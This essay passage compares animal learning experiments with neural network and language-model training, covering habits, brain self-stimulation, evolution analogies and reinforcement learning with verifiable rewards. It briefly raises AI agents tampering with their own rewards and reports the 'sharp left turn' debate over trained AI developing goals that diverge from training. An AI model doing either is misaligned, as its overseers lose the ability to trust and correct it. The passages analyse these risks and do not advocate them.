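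In a 1982 study, Adams varied how much training rats received. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less than their comparison group after the pellets had made them ill. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses pressed about as much as their comparison group, although they too now rejected the pellets. More reinforcement had made the rats' pressing less dependent on the reinforcer. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between the lever and pressing, until the lever can trigger pressing by itself.

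In reinforcement learning terms, the rats with little training behaved like a model-based learner, and those with more training like a model-free one. However, a simple model-free learner would fail this test no matter how little or how much it had been trained.

Long training does not always produce habits in rats. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats with a choice of actions still responded to devaluation after extensive training. Dickinson's explanation is that a well-practised rat with one lever presses at a steady rate, so it rarely notices that more pressing brings more food. A rat that switches between two actions keeps noticing what each one brings. Schedules on which extra presses earn little extra food also make habits more likely, which fits this explanation. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that, after at least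 100 training sessions, rats that pressed for alcohol still pressed less on average once they had drunk their fill. Some individuals had become less sensitive to devaluation and others more sensitive.

A single rat can pass the test with one behavior and fail it with another. The rats exposed to amphetamine kept pressing the lever but made fewer visits to the tray where the food used to arrive. Their lever pressing was a habit, while their tray visits still depended on what the food was worth to them.

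### The search for habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people also form habits through repetition. Volunteers pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days pressed as much as before.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce this effect, the last two of which copied Tricomi's procedure closely.

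| What people worked for | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 2 trials per signal (36 people) | 33 trials per signal (38 people) |
| Avoiding loud noises | 4 trials per signal (24 people) | 48 or 96 trials per signal (24 people each) |
| Coins worth points | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture (the same 43 people) |
| M&Ms and corn chips | About 1,900 presses (33 people) | About 8,600 presses (31 people) |
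| M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 presses (24 people) | About 11,400 presses (27 people) |

To devalue an outcome, the researchers disconnected one of the two shock electrodes, removed an earpiece, announced that some coins would now lose points, or let people fill up on one snack. People adjusted well. In the first experiment, they responded 74 per cent less to the signal for the disconnected electrode, but only 2 per cent less to the other signal. None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. In each of the last three, the results were about four times as likely if training had no effect on flexibility as if it had one. The first two, which tested avoidance, gave only weak evidence either way.

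De Wit and colleagues leave open the possibility that people form habits. Their volunteers still pressed quite often for snacks they no longer wanted, and three days may be too short to form a strong habit, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average to form an everyday one. People may also form habits in the laboratory and override them. The devaluation test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak control over a habit, because both lead to the same presses.

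Two other teams later failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but most of their volunteers ignored the devaluation even after one day. Both teams took this to mean that the task creates habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many of these people still wanted the food, because they didn't have to eat it immediately and could have been earning snacks for later. The researchers replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again made no difference, but most students now stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. This is a good reason to distrust the claim that habits form in a day, since the earlier volunteers would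 have kept pressing whether they were acting from habit or saving chocolate for later.

Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that players of a phone game became less sensitive to devaluation with longer training, though the most enthusiastic players, who practised the most, tended to remain flexible. The task in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but its designers had to exclude 30 to 50 per cent of participants and have not yet compared it with other measures of habit. Another standard test reverses the rule, so that responding now prevents the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test did not reveal habits either.

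These results also weaken the comparison between habits and model-free learning. De Wit and colleagues point to studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning in one task were more flexible after devaluation in another. But their reliance on model-free learning did not predict how habitual they were.

### Learning what food is worth

Hull's theory implies that a full rat should press less than a hungry one, because its drive is lower. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press for pellets, fed some of them well, and tested them all without pellets. The well-fed rats pressed as much as the hungry ones, unless they had already eaten those pellets on a full stomach. Likewise, rats trained when they were not hungry pressed more when hungry only if they had previously eaten the pellets while hungry.

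Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. On their account, how much a rat presses a lever depends on the value it has learned for the food, and it has to taste the food in a new state to learn that the value has changed. Suppose a rat has learned while hungry that a pellet is worth 10. If it has never eaten one while full, it has no other value to use, so when it is full it keeps pressing for food it would barely eat.

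This makes the devaluation test ambiguous, because a rat that keeps pressing may have a habit or may still want the food based on its old value. Dickinson and Balleine found that well-trained rats needed more meals in the new state before they pressed less. This was because they had eaten so many pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed so many times.

Illness can work in the same way. Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session and then made them ill. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again since falling ill. The illness apparently gave them an aversion that they discovered only when they next tasted the sugar water. If people were the same, someone made ill by a food would keep ordering it until they next tasted it.

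Rescorla got a different result. His hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After becoming ill once after eating one of the foods, they avoided the action that had produced it, even though they had not tasted that food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the results might differ because of how close the actions were to the food. In their apparatus, a rat had to press a lever and then push a flap to reach sugar water, and rats that had been ill pushed the flap less even if they had not tasted the sugar water again. Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so pressing or pulling was the last thing his rats did before going to the food.

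To test this idea, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, for sugar water. They made half of the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats made ill immediately after training performed the second action less. In another experiment, all the rats were made ill straight after training, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

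Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat's last step towards food depends on a Pavlovian process, which responds at once when the food's value changes, while earlier steps depend on what the rat has learned by tasting the food. This might also explain why rats that lacked sodium approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in that state, since the lever signalled that salt was about to arrive.

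### Pressing for the signal itself

The devaluation test cannot distinguish a desire for food from a desire for the reward signal. A pellet that has become disgusting should no longer produce much of a signal, so a rat that wanted only the signal would also press the lever less. To tell these desires apart, an experimenter would have to offer the signal without the food, and let the rat experience both options before it chooses.

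| What training left in the rat | After illness makes the food disgusting | When the rat can choose food or the signal alone |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of pressing | Keeps pressing | Keeps using the old lever |
| A desire for food | Presses less | Chooses food |
| A desire for the signal | Presses less | Chooses whichever gives more signal |

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, found a way to provide something like the signal alone. They had implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received a pulse of current. They then let rats press a lever that sent a brief current into their brains but provided no food and met no other bodily need. Rats with the electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour and nearly stopped when the experimenters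 turned the current off.

Olds later found that rats would cross a floor that shocked their feet to get to the lever for this stimulation. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

This is the best evidence that an animal can pursue the signal itself, but a high rate of pressing doesn't prove it. Current that acts as a reinforcer could create a strong habit of pressing in a rat that wants nothing. A habit should continue after the current is turned off, however, and these rats soon stopped. They may have been pressing for the current and noticed its absence. But each pulse also leaves a brief urge to press again, and rats often need a free pulse to start again after a pause, so they may have stopped because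 the urge had worn off.

An electrode also activates many kinds of nerve fibre, so the current may not reproduce the signal that food causes. More recent experiments reduced this problem by using a laser to activate only the rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats still worked for the stimulation.

Even if the rats did want the signal, they had learned that a lever produced it. A rat that has only ever earned food has had no chance to get the signal without the food. Self-stimulation therefore shows what rats may pursue once they learn to get the signal directly, but not whether they wanted the signal when they pressed for food. The same question arises about artificial agents that could tamper with their own rewards.

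### Wanting and liking

Even if the current felt good to the rats, that may not be why they pressed. Schultz (2006) points out in *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward* that pleasure may only accompany reinforcement rather than cause it.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. They use "liking" to mean the pleasure of getting a reward, and "wanting" to mean how strongly rewards and their cues attract an animal. They judge liking from facial reactions, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum would not eat and had to be fed by tube, yet they reacted to sugar in their mouths as normal rats do.

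Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found the opposite combination in 1991. Stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, but they showed no more signs of liking the taste of sugar and, if anything, showed more signs of disgust. A rat that presses a lever for similar stimulation may therefore not enjoy it.

Wanting in Berridge and Robinson's sense also differs from ordinary desire. Schultz argues that a desire must be about something, so the animal must represent the reward it is after. A cue can attract an animal without any such representation. Olds and Milner's current might just have made the lever attractive, in which case the rats wanted the lever without representing the signal.

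Schultz doubts this theory of dopamine because it concerns only the approach to rewards and fits poorly with the evidence that dopamine drives learning. He also warns that nobody knows what animals feel, which is a fair objection to treating a lick of the lips as proof of pleasure. But it doesn't undermine the finding that a rat's eagerness to eat and its reaction to the taste can change independently, so psychologists cannot use one to measure the other.

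The rats in Adams's two groups had pressed the same kind of lever for the same pellets, and until the pellets made them ill, nothing in their behaviour showed that only one group was working for food. An experimenter cannot tell what an animal wants from even a complete record of which actions earned reward. To find out, the experimenter has to separate things that always occurred together in training and see which of them the animal still pursues.

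## Does training a network correspond to evolution or to a lifetime?

Adams's rats had to learn that a lever produced sugar pellets, but they had inherited their taste for sugar. A neural network usually starts with random weights and inherits nothing similar, so it isn't obvious which part of an animal's history its training resembles. People who compare the two usually use one of three mappings.

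| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | All of training | Use of the trained network, for example in one conversation |
| Training as a lifetime | People's design of the reward, the architecture and the learning rule | All of training |
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining on text | Later training on reward |

The choice affects what we can infer about networks from animals. If training is like evolution, reward corresponds to reproductive success, which animals don't think about. If training is like a lifetime, reward corresponds to the signal that sugar causes in a rat's brain.

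### What evolution supplies

Evolution gives an animal a body, which limits what it can do, along with reflexes, drives such as hunger, and social motives. Thorndike's chicks, for example, preferred the alley that led to other chicks and grain. Zador (2019) mentions in *A critique of pure learning* that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When a mother of one species raises pups of the other, the pups still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from her.

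Innate behaviour helps young animals survive. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while an otherwise equal competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive the month. But evolution can't prepare an animal for facts that differ from place to place. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

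*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature doesn't define a reward function for animals. Evolution therefore also has to explain what they find rewarding. Hamidi and Deacon add that theories based on bodily needs don't remove this problem, because they still rely on evolution to explain the setpoints.

### Selecting a reward function

If training corresponds to a lifetime, whoever chooses the reward function takes the place of evolution. In 2010, Singh and colleagues ran two more simulations in their work on inherited rewards, looking for the reward function that gave a learner the highest average fitness across the environments it might be born into. The obvious candidate is a fitness-based reward, which the learner receives whenever its fitness rises.

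In the first simulation, an agent lived on a grid with boxes in two of the corners. Fitness was the number of times it ate. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version gave these rewards:

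| Agent's situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, a box just opening | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other case | −0.05 |

Opening a box was slightly less unpleasant than doing anything else while hungry. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes that held nothing, and it was ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

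The second simulation had three corridors, with a worm at the end of one. After the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when it reached it. It planned with a learned model, but the model wrongly assumed that the agent's current view contained everything relevant. The researchers combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty, which was

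1 − 1 / (steps since the agent last took this action in this place)

An action that the agent last took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one from ten steps ago earns 0.9.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one that acted at random. Its model kept predicting worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck. A novelty reward kept another agent searching.

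These results show how evolution could favour curiosity in animals that never connect it with food. However, the researchers searched a set of reward functions built from features they had picked, rather than simulating evolution. The advantage also depended on the learner's limits. With a long enough life and a complete view of an unchanging environment, the first agent could have learned the best behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward.

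Other researchers have simulated evolution and learning together. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a 1991 algorithm in which evolution set the starting weights of two networks, one for choosing actions and one for evaluating them. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes a 2007 model in which simulated robots learned skills from evolved rewards during a "childhood phase". This approach needs a lot of computation, because testing each inherited reward takes at least one whole lifetime of learning.

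### Mice and artificial agents in the same maze

Designers usually choose an agent's reward, and they may leave out things that evolution gave to animals. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight thirsty mice with artificial agents. The mice crossed an arena with obstacles to get water, while a robot chased them and blew air at them if it got close. The agents learned in a simulated copy of the arena, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff of air.

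The mice reached the goal without being caught 86 per cent of the time, and the agents about 80 per cent. But the mice often waited near the entrance and kept close to the walls, while the agents headed almost straight for the goal. A mouse avoided the robot after one puff, but an agent usually needed several.

Han and colleagues made two changes to the agents. The first multiplied the penalty for bad experiences by 200 when the agent learned from them. The second lowered the value of places where the choice of action mattered a great deal:

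adjusted value = value of the chosen action − α × variance of the values of all possible actions

Suppose α is 0.5. In an exposed spot, one action is worth 0.9 and the other −0.9, so the variance is 0.81 and the adjusted value is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.5. In a sheltered spot, both actions are worth 0.6, so the variance is 0 and the value stays at 0.6. The agent now prefers shelter, although the best action in the exposed spot is worth more.

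| Measure | Original agent | Changed agent | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the places mice visited | 20.9% | 86.1% | – |
| Runs with waiting near the start | 0% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| Average steps per run | 7.09 | 13.89 | 14.04 |

The overlap measures only whether both had visited a place, not how often or in what order. The changed agents also spent more time in the middle of the arena than the mice did, and Han and colleagues suspect that the mice's wall-following is innate. The researchers designed the changes after watching the mice, so the close match doesn't show that mouse brains work this way, but it reveals how much the original result depended on the designers' guess about reward. They had made the water and the puff equally important because both seemed mild, but a small animal may have inherited a much stronger aversion to being caught.

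Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT-4 control the simulated mouse in fewer trials. It wrote that it was moving cautiously, but it took risks much as the original agents did. Training on text had not given this early language model a mouse's caution.

### How much a genome can hold

To treat pretraining as evolution, we have to compare a model's weights with what an animal inherits. Zador calculates that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections among about 100 billion neurons. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need

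100 trillion × 37 = 3,700 trillion bits

Listing every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the genome encoded nothing else. Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for growing a brain. Simple rules can specify a lot of wiring. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

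The limit applies only to large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome can specify all of them. The calculation also does not show how much of a mammal's behaviour is learned, since a short rule might produce complicated behaviour.

Developers who train a pretrained model further normally start with all its weights, whereas an animal inherits only what fits in its genome. Zador thinks this limit may favour general rules that work for many tasks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), he and his colleagues compress a large artificial network's weights into a much smaller description. The rebuilt networks can perform well before any further training, so a bottleneck doesn't rule out detailed innate skills.

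Zador also suggests that ordinary network training, in which people supply the right answers, could be called "supervised evolution". He argues that a network's training data must provide both what an animal inherits through evolution and what it learns during its lifetime. On this view, none of the three mappings is exact.

### Sutton and Karpathy

Richard Sutton objects to using imitation as a starting point at all. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), a September interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that animals learn by predicting what will happen and trying things out. A language model learns from examples of what a person did in a given situation. Sutton thinks animals never get such examples, and noted that squirrels don't go to school. He also denied that predicting text is a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence the text that comes next. He sees no way to say that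 one response is better than another without a goal, so he doesn't count what the model learns as useful prior knowledge.

Patel replied that people learn many skills by copying. For example, someone in the Arctic can't work out from scratch how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so they have to imitate experienced hunters. Sutton agreed, but considered imitation a small addition to the learning that people share with other animals.

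Young songbirds are a harder case for Sutton, because many species learn their song by copying an adult's. But a bird can't hear which muscles to move, so it has to practise until its song sounds right. He makes a similar point about babies, who may try to copy a sound but have no example of the movements that produce it. A language model's training, by contrast, supplies the exact token the model should have produced.

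The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied to Sutton in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), his own interview with Patel a month later. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned this from reward, so Karpathy concluded that evolution had built the ability in. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a model starting abilities by pretraining it to imitate text from the internet. Karpathy therefore called pretraining "crappy evolution." He compares the result to a ghost that mimics people, and he doesn't think it is anything like an animal.

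At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on agents that lacked this starting point and had to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They rarely stumbled on a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

Patel raised the problem of the genome's size, and suggested that evolution provides a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He said that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits that let the model learn from the text in its context. He thought the circuits were more valuable and that too many facts might hold a model back.

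The zebra is a good counterexample to Sutton's picture of animals that learn nearly everything from experience, but it doesn't show that pretraining resembles evolution in other ways. A model learns facts such as the name of France's capital from text that people wrote, while a zebra inherits no such facts. In that respect, pretraining is closer to the cultural learning in Patel's seal example. The comparison with evolution works best when limited to the role each process plays, since both give a learner some behavior before reward arrives.

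### Selected for fitness, but wanting food

In a well-known argument about AI, all of training corresponds to evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, their success in passing on copies of their genes, including through relatives). Yet it produced people who want food, sex and company, and hardly anyone who wants more copies of their genes. Developers who select networks for high reward might likewise produce networks with goals other than reward.

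In 2022 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used this argument to predict a "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a sudden improvement in an AI's abilities that carries over to new situations when its apparently good goals do not. Soares points out that when people became able to reason about fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. According to Yudkowsky, abilities and goals differ because failed predictions correct a false belief, while a goal that fits the training but differs elsewhere causes no such failure.

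To explain why animals want food, Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an animal does better wanting food and sex than wanting descendants, unless it understands the world perfectly. These desires therefore need not be evolutionary mistakes. They become unreliable when the world changes, as when a rat that likes sweetness finds saccharin. Developers have the same problem if a network's later tasks differ from those in training.

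Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between training and evolution. The animals in a generation together take billions of learning steps during their lives. When they die, what they learned is lost, and evolution keeps only a slight change in which traits are common. According to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope thinks human abilities grew so fast because culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. A network in training already keeps what it learns from one update to the next, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

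Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but thinks Pope explains only how people pass ideas on, not how they reject bad ideas and build on good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. Byrnes argues that an AI with the same ability could go far beyond what it learned in training and face choices that its training never covered, as people did when they invented contraception.

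Pope's objection is strongest against using human history to predict a sudden jump in ability. It is weaker against the narrower claim that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another, because that claim doesn't depend on how fast abilities grow. But human evolution is only one case, so it doesn't show how often this happens in networks. Selection also shaped human desires only indirectly, through the genome and a lifetime of learning, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly.

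Training as a whole does correspond to evolution for one kind of network, the kind trained by meta-learning. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes meta-learning as two nested loops, a slow one that runs across many tasks and a fast one within each task. The networks that learned which slot machine paid more while their weights were fixed had already been through a slow loop of this kind. Language models can also learn from the text in their context, so a single conversation is a little like a lifetime, though the model normally starts the next conversation without what it learned.

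Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that developers write, including the reward function, and a lifetime to training. He has called for a field of research on reward function design, because computer scientists have worked far more on learning algorithms than on which rewards would produce which motives. His main evidence that this question has useful answers is that people's innate rewards, combined with what they learn, often lead them to care about others. Neuroscientists don't yet know which signals in the hypothalamus and brainstem are responsible.

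## Is training a pretrained language model like shaping an animal?

A pretrained language model can already do a lot before it receives any reward, just as a newborn zebra can already run. An animal trainer has to build a new behaviour out of old ones, and Skinner called his method for doing this shaping. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, he first fed it whenever it turned slightly towards the spot. Once the bird turned that way often, he withheld food until it moved closer, then until it pushed its head forward, and finally until its beak touched the spot. The pigeon might never have pecked the spot on its own, but at each stage Skinner fed it for something it already did occasionally.

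Like an animal trainer, a developer who trains a language model on reward cannot reward a behaviour that never occurs. Skinner's method and the developer's algorithm both select from the learner's repertoire, which is the set of behaviours it already produces.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. As in the earlier example with eight attempts, the baseline is the average score for a group of responses to one prompt, but this algorithm also divides by the standard deviation:

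weight on a response = (its score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

This weight replaces the bracketed term in the policy-gradient formula. The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary, and dividing by it makes a rare success count for more. If one of 16 responses passes, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the pass gets a weight of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight pass, each pass gets a weight of 1 and each failure −1.

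If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the reward produces no update, just as when all of them pass. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are therefore the ones that teach it least. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds,

chance that a group of 16 contains a success = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

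| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Groups needed, on average, to get one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |

At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the model makes about 10,000 attempts for each success. Training on easier problems may raise that rate because it updates the same weights.

When food stops coming, an animal often tries a wider range of behaviours for a while, which lets the trainer pick out a better one. A group of responses that all fail doesn't make a model's next attempts more varied. Developers can change this by scoring each failure as −1 and not subtracting the average score, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. This makes every failed response less probable and leaves more probability for responses the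 model has not yet tried.

### How engineers reach a missing behaviour

When success is too rare, developers can give partial credit, start with easier tasks, show the model examples or tell it what they want.

Partial credit is the closest of these to shaping. A grader can score a program by the share of tests it passes. In group training, when most responses pass two tests out of ten, one that passes three scores above average and becomes more probable. Once most responses pass three, a response has to pass four to gain the same advantage. The standard rises automatically as the model improves, whereas Skinner had to decide when to raise his. But partial credit helps only if passing more tests leads towards a correct program. A program that returns every list unchanged will pass the sorting tests whose lists are already in order, yet it is no closer to sorting.

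Cai and colleagues combined easier tasks with examples. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They then picked 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit and trained it to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to them. Next, they used ordinary group training on a range of hard problems that still produced some successes. They ran this cycle three times. On average, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points with reward alone.

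The teacher's solutions make this less like shaping, because they supply the behaviour from outside. A dog trainer does the same by pressing a dog's hindquarters down until it sits, and only then rewarding it.

Skinner couldn't instruct a pigeon to peck a spot, but a developer can instruct a pretrained model to show its working and put the final answer in a box. The model will often do so before it has received any reward for it.

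### Does reward add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Skinner claimed that shaping produces complicated behaviour that an animal would otherwise never show. Computer scientists disagree about whether reward does the same for language models or only makes existing abilities more reliable. They have argued mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check grades the model's output.

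Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They counted a problem as solved if any of many attempts was correct. The table shows their results for the model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Correct on a single attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
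|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training with reward, the model did much better on its first attempt but could solve slightly fewer problems in total. The same happened with other models and with programming and visual problems. On one set of 30 competition problems, the trained model solved 19, and the original model solved those and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward had made the model more likely to choose good solutions it could already produce. A model trained instead to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested.

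A model with 256 attempts at a problem might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's working on the 25 hardest problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

Chen and colleagues accept these totals but dispute the conclusion. If a problem yields one success in a group of eight, the model probably solves it about an eighth of the time, so it is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't add to the total, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, so the model may stop solving other problems. In their experiment, some problems the model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to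 solve a larger number. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its total on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

However, when a trained model solves a new problem, it is hard to tell whether it could occasionally have solved it before training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues admit that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. The dispute is therefore about how rare a behaviour must be before training for us to call it new afterwards.

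*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that earlier studies stopped training too soon. With longer training, their model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained as agents. Their success rate rose however many attempts they were allowed, and they solved some prompts they had never solved before. By contrast, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training can damage a model's performance on problems it rarely solves, and proposes keeping the model's original behaviour on those problems.

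Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, side with Yue. When they trained a small model on school mathematics, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. They looked inside the model for signs that it had become better at recognising mistakes in reasoning and found none. But the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take this rise as proof that the model already had the knowledge, although the 94.5 per cent before training is better evidence for that, because the rise is consistent with either view.

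*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step can greatly raise the chance of success. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete a 40-step solution about once in 7,500 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises that to 95 per cent, it will succeed about once in eight. None of the steps is new, but the model can now solve a problem it had almost no chance of solving before. Skinner's pigeon likewise learned to walk to a spot and peck it by combining movements it could already make. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence so far, since it allows reward to produce new solutions from steps the model could already perform.

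### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

If training mainly brings out existing behaviour, even a poor reward might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
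| Nothing (the reward was random) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Before training, this model wrote Python code in about 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. The answers with code were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training with the random reward or the reward for incorrect answers, it wrote code in about 90 per cent or more of its answers. Rewards unrelated to correctness usually failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families, and made some of them worse.

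Random rewards should raise the probability of any behaviour as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues think they instead favour common behaviours because of a safety limit in the algorithm, which stops pushing a token once its probability has changed too much, typically to below 0.8 or above 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72, but it can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. The limit therefore restrains decreases in common tokens more than increases, and common behaviours gradually become more common. Skinner gave a broadly similar explanation for his pigeons' rituals. He thought that food given at arbitrary times strengthened whatever the birds were already doing.

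Other researchers doubt this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of a problem, Qwen could complete the rest word for word more than half the time, while a Llama model could do so less than 4 per cent of the time. On new problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds gains from random rewards in other models too. It argues that the bias from the safety limit is too small to teach a model anything, and that the gains depend on how strong the model already is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved, partly because the studies used different models and prompts.

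Random rewards are also unreliable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes 32 runs of random-reward training on an OLMo model with school mathematics questions. Three runs ended with gains of over ten points, but in 15 the model's accuracy fell to 5 per cent or less. So a good result after training doesn't show that the model learned any mathematics from the reward, and a single run may be weak evidence of the reward's effect.

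### A repertoire made of human text

A pigeon's repertoire consists of movements that its body and past make likely. A language model's repertoire comes from text people wrote, so it includes proofs, computer programs, apologies and descriptions of cheating. Reward would be nearly useless without pretraining. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of just ten tokens, and a model that picked tokens at random would almost never write anything worth rewarding.

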